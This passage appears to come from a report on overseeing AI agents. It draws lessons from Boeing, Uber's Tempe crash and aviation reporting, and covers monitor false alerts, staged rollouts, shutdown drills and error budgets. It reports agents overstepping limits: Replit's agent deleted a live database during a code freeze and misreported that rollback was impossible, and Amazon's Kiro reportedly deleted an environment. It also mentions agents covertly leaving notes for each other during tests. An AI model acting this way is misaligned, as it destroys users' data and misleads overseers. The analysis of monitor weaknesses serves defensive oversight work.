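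Enforcement has begun mostly under other laws. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve documents after the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama, which has no frontier AI act, later subpoenaed the company. The European Commission could not request information, demand access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The breach took place three weeks before that date.

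### When the maker's own staff do the certifying

A regulator with strong legal powers can still become too dependent on the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the work. These employees represent the FAA, while the manufacturer pays their salaries and manages their careers.

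Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry after its rival Airbus announced the A320neo. As Barkett and colleagues recount, modifying the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

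An investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that pressure over cost and schedule had jeopardised safety. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1m per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down anything that might lead the FAA to require that training. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

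In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Employees who felt pressure may have been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were afraid, so the true share could be lower or higher. But an arrangement that depends on these employees to give the regulator bad news is fragile if even a quarter of them are afraid to do so.

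The committee found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, e-mailed the head of the 737 programme to warn that exhausted employees were working out of sequence to meet the production schedule. He recommended stopping the line and wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane." He later told the committee that, when he said the military would stop for such problems, the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept production going. After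 the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and the board, but again did not get the result he wanted.

Boeing denied any link between factory conditions and the crashes, and investigators mainly blamed MCAS and its faulty inputs. Pierson's warning is therefore weak evidence that stopping production would have saved the passengers. It is better evidence of the weakness of raising warnings inside the company, since everyone he wrote to at Boeing before the second crash had an interest in delivering aircraft.

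Delegation has a reasonable justification, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat all their work. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more say over who may represent it and forbade managers to interfere with those representatives.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

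The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore receive a clean report. A developer could also release several models between annual audits.

The EU code relies partly on oversight inside the company. One way to satisfy it is to give an executive who does not run research or products the job of monitoring risk. Signatories must also explain why they chose an outside evaluator or why they did not use one. But a company acting in good faith may deliver its full report on a model up to 15 business days after putting the model on the market, provided it sends an interim version first. Officials could therefore find a serious problem in the full report when the model is already in use.

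Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. They would see problems earlier than evaluators who receive a nearly finished model a few days before launch. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in May might have heard about the message board and asked whether agents were using it in other tests.

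The arrangement differs from the FAA's because embedded evaluators would be outsiders working in the company, rather than company employees working for the regulator. They could still come under similar pressure if the company pays them or can withdraw their access after a harsh report. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who do not need the developer's cooperation for access, are funded independently of it, and are free to publish their findings. A voluntary commitment guarantees none of this. The first test will be whether an evaluator can take an urgent finding to a regulator without the company's permission.

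### Reporting without blame

People who have made a mistake are often the first to know about it, and they have good reason to keep quiet. American aviation deals with this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told their airline, which warned its pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Within two years, the Federal Aviation Administration created the reporting system to pass such warnings between airlines.

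Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send safety reports to NASA. NASA runs the reporting system because the FAA punishes violations, so pilots might not trust the FAA with their reports. Analysts read each report and may telephone the sender for details. They then return the part of the form with the sender's name on it, remove other identifying details and add the report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but cannot order them to act.

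The sender receives limited protection in return. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it still records the violation but does not fine the sender or suspend their licence, provided they filed within ten days, acted inadvertently and had no recent violations. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can show that a hazard exists but not how often it occurs.

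Barkett and colleagues want a similar anonymous, blame-free system for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine safety-critical industries for lessons on designing one. Several features of aviation would be hard to copy.

Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without names is hard to trace. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of agents leaving notes on a package server could identify both the company and the team. Analysts would have to publish general patterns and withhold the details, which would make the reports less useful to engineers elsewhere. They would also have to keep software flaws secret until someone fixed them.

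AI researchers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so the FAA's bargain would offer them little. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs, their shares or their reputation with colleagues. Protection would have to bind employers and cover researchers who are not "covered employees". Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle has not yet been shown to hold in practice.

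AI has an advantage over aviation, where pilots report from memory, because developers can keep a record of nearly everything an agent did. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish these records after an incident, along with what their engineers had asked for. Full publication might expose private data or methods that attackers could use, but a trusted body could examine the records confidentially.

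### Who should decide

Jackson thought OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but objected to the company making that decision itself. Companies profit from having the best model on the market, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the cancellation. Jackson wants a legal framework under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

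Requiring outside approval need not take away a company's choice to hold a model back, which a reader's reply under the article said belongs only to the model's creator. The regulator could also stop a model that the company wanted to release. A common rule would put cautious companies at less of a disadvantage, because competitors in the same market would face the same review.

Government approval does not remove schedule pressure, however. NASA was a government agency when it launched Challenger, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. An AI regulator might want its country's companies to win a race, or might approve whatever an impatient president favoured. The regulator would need some protection from politicians as well as from developers.

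Expertise is a harder problem. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so expertise builds up inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind every year. A regulator could hire former employees, but many own shares in the companies they would judge. It could rely on the developer's tests, but that would move it closer to the FAA's position. Requiring the developer to make a safety case would help, because a few experts can check an argument for flaws with less effort than they would need to repeat all the work behind it.

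Giving more outsiders access also raises the risk that trade secrets, security flaws or the model itself will leak. Under the Illinois act, developers can require auditors to work on the premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These precautions are sensible for the most sensitive material, but an auditor without notes will struggle to compare what different teams said. Keeping outsiders away has not made developers' own systems secure, either.

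Outside reviews take time and money, and whether they are worthwhile depends on the danger. In the earlier invented example, a $20m delay was worth its cost only after a warning had arrived. The same would be true of a $20m outside review that was certain to expose the defect. If a model had a 2% chance of causing $200bn of damage, a review that was sure to prevent it would be worth up to $4bn.

On these figures, compulsory approval makes sense for models that could do extreme damage and for those that have prompted a credible warning, but not for every update to a chatbot. If the developer decides which models those are, it has a reason to classify its own as harmless, the same incentive that GovAI identified in Anthropic's old policy. The state laws avoid this by classifying models by computing power, which outsiders can check more easily than danger. The measure is crude, though, because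 a small model may be good at hacking and a large one may be harmless.

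## Running agents in production

The American state laws on incident reports apply to the companies that develop frontier models. An insurer or retailer that runs agents on its own systems has its own launch dates and must arrange most checks itself. It may have built the agents or bought them from a supplier that can change the underlying model at any time.

Many of the warnings such a company receives will be automatic alerts. Even with a good monitor, nearly all of them may be false.

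### Why most alerts are false

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents handle a million sessions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it raises nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 112 is correct.

The monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. Because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, it produces far more false alerts than true ones.

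If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a day's alerts require 168 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Each person would check 48 alerts a day and see no real ones on about two days in three. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, and would discover the mistakes only if the harm came to light in some other way. Staff who start closing alerts after a glance are therefore acting on experience, and they have little choice if the company employs five reviewers instead of 21.

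Engineers may also mute the noisiest rule in the monitor. If that rule produces 400 of the false alerts and three of the true ones, muting it shortens the queue by 40% but cuts the real alerts from nine to six. Nobody notices the loss because the muted alerts never reach the reviewers. A company can limit the damage by making every mute expire after two weeks and having someone check a sample of the muted alerts. It can also plant known bad sessions in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

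OpenAI's rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can prove an alert false within 30 minutes. This would be unworkable at this volume because a new alert would arrive every 86 seconds.

### Making alerts worth reading

The company can make the monitor stricter, add a second check, or send only the most serious alerts for urgent review. The table compares these options, again with invented figures.

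| Arrangement | False alerts for urgent review | True alerts for urgent review | Share that are real | Harmful sessions that miss urgent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 | 1 |
| Stricter monitor, which catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 100 | 6 | 1 in 18 | 4 |
| Original monitor, then a second check that passes on 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 50 | 8.1 | 1 in 7 | 1.9 |
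| Original monitor, with urgent review only for sessions that could do irreversible damage | 20 | 7.2 | 1 in 4 | 2.8 |

The stricter monitor is the cheapest option, but it misses four times as many harmful sessions. A second check does better because it examines only about 1,000 sessions and can spend more time or computing power on each. These figures assume that the second check makes different mistakes from the first monitor. The same misleading explanation may fool a second AI model that reads the same transcript, so the second check should use other evidence. For example, if the first monitor flags a possible deletion, the second can check whether the records are still in the database.

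Severity levels should depend on what a session could damage as well as how suspicious it looks. The last row assumes that only 20,000 of the million sessions have permission to do something irreversible, such as deleting records or sending money, and that eight of the ten harmful sessions are among them. Reviewers look at alerts from those sessions immediately and at the rest the next day. The other two harmful sessions may still do damage, but the company can repair it.

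Limits on an agent's permissions help even when nobody reads the alert. An agent with read-only access to a customer's record may still leak it but cannot delete it. In the formula for weighing a delay, permission limits reduce L, the loss if the system has a defect. They also shorten the urgent queue, because fewer sessions can do irreversible damage.

A company can also limit an agent by having a person approve each risky action, but people may stop reading the requests if they receive too many. The company should therefore require approval for only a few kinds of action and block others altogether.

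### The Tempe crash

Uber's self-driving unit had to deal with false alarms on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

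The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to suppress emergency braking for one second, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the danger and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car could brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

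Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on and its sensors working perfectly. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

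These choices left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that rarely fails. Someone reviewing hundreds of false alerts can lose attention in the same way.

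Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. It then introduced a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona through insufficient oversight of testing.

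When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false emergency braking. However, its cars now drove no faster than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. False alarms may have been rarer than Uber had feared, or driving more slowly may have made them tolerable.

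### The warning e-mail and the demonstration ride

Five days before the crash, manager Robbie Miller e-mailed the head of the self-driving unit and other executives and lawyers. BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* quotes his warning that the cars were "routinely in accidents". He wrote that a car had been damaged almost every other day in February, and that senior managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks. He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. He also wanted a co-driver back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

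*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports Uber's statement that an internal safety review also included the information in the e-mail. Five days was a short time to restructure a test programme, and the published extracts do not mention the software fault that made the car misjudge Herzberg's path. But Uber could have restored the second operator without new technology, or paused testing until it had enough staff to do so.

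The NTSB mentions neither Miller's e-mail nor schedule pressure in its account of Uber's operations. The evidence about deadlines comes from journalists. Citing the New York Times, Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December of that year. *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* (Matousek), which also drew on the Times, reported that employees were anxious to impress chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi on a test ride planned for April. Some were also concerned about the change to a single operator.

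Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. In a November 2017 document, a product manager set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by e-mail that they were disabling the car's ability to brake or swerve sharply in an emergency.

The timing suggests that the demonstration may have influenced the decision, but the documents do not prove it. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. But the engineers gave a safety reason in their e-mail, writing that a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber later gave the NTSB a similar explanation.

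There is better evidence that Uber's measure of progress encouraged risk. The unit counted how many miles its cars drove without human help, so an operator who took control would make the figures look worse. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". A company that judges its agents by the share of tasks they complete without human help gives its staff a similar reason not to intervene.

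### Setting the conditions before the date

Before a staged rollout, a company should write down the conditions for leaving each stage, estimate how long they will take to meet, and only then announce a launch date. If the date comes first, people will be tempted to choose conditions that the agent can meet in the time available.

A plan for the invented company might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
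|---|---|---|
| Trial on copies of real tasks | Propose actions for staff to judge, but carry out none | No destructive proposal in 3,000 tasks |
| 1% of sessions | Take actions the company can reverse | No serious harm in 300,000 sessions, and staff answer every urgent alert within an hour |
| 10% of sessions | The same, plus payments of up to $100 | No serious harm in three million sessions, and staff pass a shutdown and recovery drill |
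| All sessions | Receive further permissions one at a time | None, but a serious failure returns the agent to the previous stage |

At the 1% stage the agent handles 10,000 sessions a day. If ten sessions in a million are harmful, a week at this stage has only about an even chance of including one. The company needs 30 days for a 95% chance, by the formula for the chance of missing a fault. Staff must then recognise the harmful session, and their monitor misses one in ten harmful sessions, so they should also read a random sample of sessions and follow up customers' complaints.

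A manager facing a launch in two weeks will want to shorten the 30 days. The company may have a good reason to agree, for example if the agent can do little damage. But someone other than the person responsible for the launch should approve the change and record the reason, because otherwise the conditions aren't binding.

The narrow permissions in the early stages prevent staff from seeing how the agent would use wider ones. Three million safe sessions in which an agent could not delete anything are little evidence of how it would use a delete command. Each new permission therefore needs its own small rollout.

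If a company buys an agent and the supplier changes the model, the company's earlier test results may no longer apply, even if the product keeps the same name. The customer should ask for notice of such changes and for the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one, because a supplier that refuses both requests in effect decides when the customer releases the new version. If the supplier agrees, the customer can put the new version through the stages again, perhaps more quickly than the first time.

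### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

A company needs to be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. An agent that is told to stop still has all its access. Cancelling the passwords and keys it uses prevents further actions, provided staff know about all of them and the agent cannot create new ones. Staff should practise this on the live service at a quiet time, because a shutdown that works in a test environment may fail on the live service if its keys are different.

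Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If an agent takes an action every ten seconds and staff need 15 minutes to notice a problem and shut it down, they may have 90 actions to examine. They can restore an edited file from an earlier version and may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but they cannot undo the disclosure once someone has read a confidential e-mail. Before launch, the company should sort the agent's possible actions by how easily they can be reversed, and withhold the irreversible ones unless the task requires them.

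In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. In a post that The Stack reproduced, Lemkin said this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. He learned from the incident how hard it can be to judge a recovery during a crisis.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent initially told Lemkin that he could not use the rollback function to retrieve the data. He recovered it manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. The Stack quoted a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly included database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on recoverable data. After an incident, staff should check the backups themselves instead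 of relying on the agent that caused the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them. These repairs suggest that the weakness was visible before the incident, since an agent working on development could reach live data. The freeze was also a warning against changes, but it seems to have been an instruction that the agent could disregard. Removing the agent's permission to write to the database would have enforced it.

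A recovery drill can reveal such weaknesses before launch. Staff copy the production system, let an agent damage the copy, and try to restore it without the agent's help. They should record how long this takes and how much recent data they lose. They should also confirm that the agent cannot delete the backups, since it could otherwise destroy them along with the data.

### Recording anomalies, and the dispute at Amazon

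Every anomaly needs a record of what happened, what else might explain it and how bad it could become. A named owner should have to answer in writing by a set date. The owner may answer that the company accepts the behaviour, but should explain why and say what new evidence would reopen the question. The owner should not close the record merely because a launch is approaching.

A million sessions a day will produce too many odd cases for staff to answer each one in writing. They can instead group similar cases into one record and count them, so that a rise from two a week to 20 is easy to see. The count should cover every team's records.

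Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in December 2025. In a disputed account, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

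Amazon rejected this explanation. According to The Decoder, its spokesperson told Reuters that the cause was "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI". The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. In a public rebuttal covered by GeekWire, it acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region.

The two accounts are more compatible than Amazon's wording suggests. An engineer may have given the agent too much access by mistake, and the agent may then have used that access destructively. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. To find out whether agents make such mistakes more often than people, the company would need to compare outages per change for agents and engineers doing similar work.

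Amazon employees also described an earlier outage involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable." If this account is accurate, the earlier outage was the warning, and an adequate written response to it would have had to address whether an agent should be able to change a live system without a second person's approval.

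After the December incident, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review and staff training, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). It also reported that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. No one has shown that this target contributed to either outage, but a company that tracks adoption of a tool should also track whether its controls are ready for that use.

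### Error budgets and irreversible harm

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use a rule that decides some release disputes in advance. They set a target for how often a service must work, called a service level objective, and treat the permitted failures as an "error budget". If the target is 99.9% availability, the budget for 30 days is

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes

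Teams use an error budget because perfect reliability is usually a bad target. A Google engineer explains in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* that each further improvement costs much more than the last and brings users less benefit. A team can therefore accept some risk and release new features while it has budget left, but must stop releasing them once the budget is spent.

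*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a policy for an imaginary game service. If the service exceeds its error budget for the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs to top-priority faults until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a review that includes at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires.

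Stopping releases makes sense for such a service because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood. Under the policy, engineers also don't have to win an argument each time they want to delay a release, because they agree on the limit when no particular launch is at stake and then only have to count failures.

The rule is harder to follow after a very large failure. An outage that uses up the whole month's budget in a day would freeze releases for a month, and Google Cloud (2018) concedes that "in practice, this may not be acceptable." It recommends that the team at least slow its releases drastically and spend the time on repairs. That may be reasonable for an online game, but teams are then most likely to relax the rule after the worst failures. A company should decide beforehand who may make an exception and what they must show.

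Error budgets suit failures that end when the service recovers, such as a page that won't load or a task that an agent has to repeat, but not irreversible harm. A 99.9% target would allow 1,000 failures among the invented company's million daily sessions. The ten harmful sessions would use only 1% of that allowance, so releases would continue even if each of those sessions destroyed a customer's records.

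Giving serious failures more weight does not solve the problem. If each destroyed record counted as 1,000 ordinary failures, the company could destroy 30 records in a month and still be within its budget. A budget of this kind also stops releases only after the harm has happened, which is too late to help the customers who lost their records.

For irreversible harm, the company can count the attempts its controls block. Suppose agents normally try to delete protected records twice a month, and the controls stop them each time. If the number rises to 12, staff should suspend the agents' permission to delete anything until they understand why. They should also do so immediately if even one protected record is deleted. The suspension is much less disruptive than a full shutdown because the agents can continue their other work, so staff can order it before they are sure that something is wrong.
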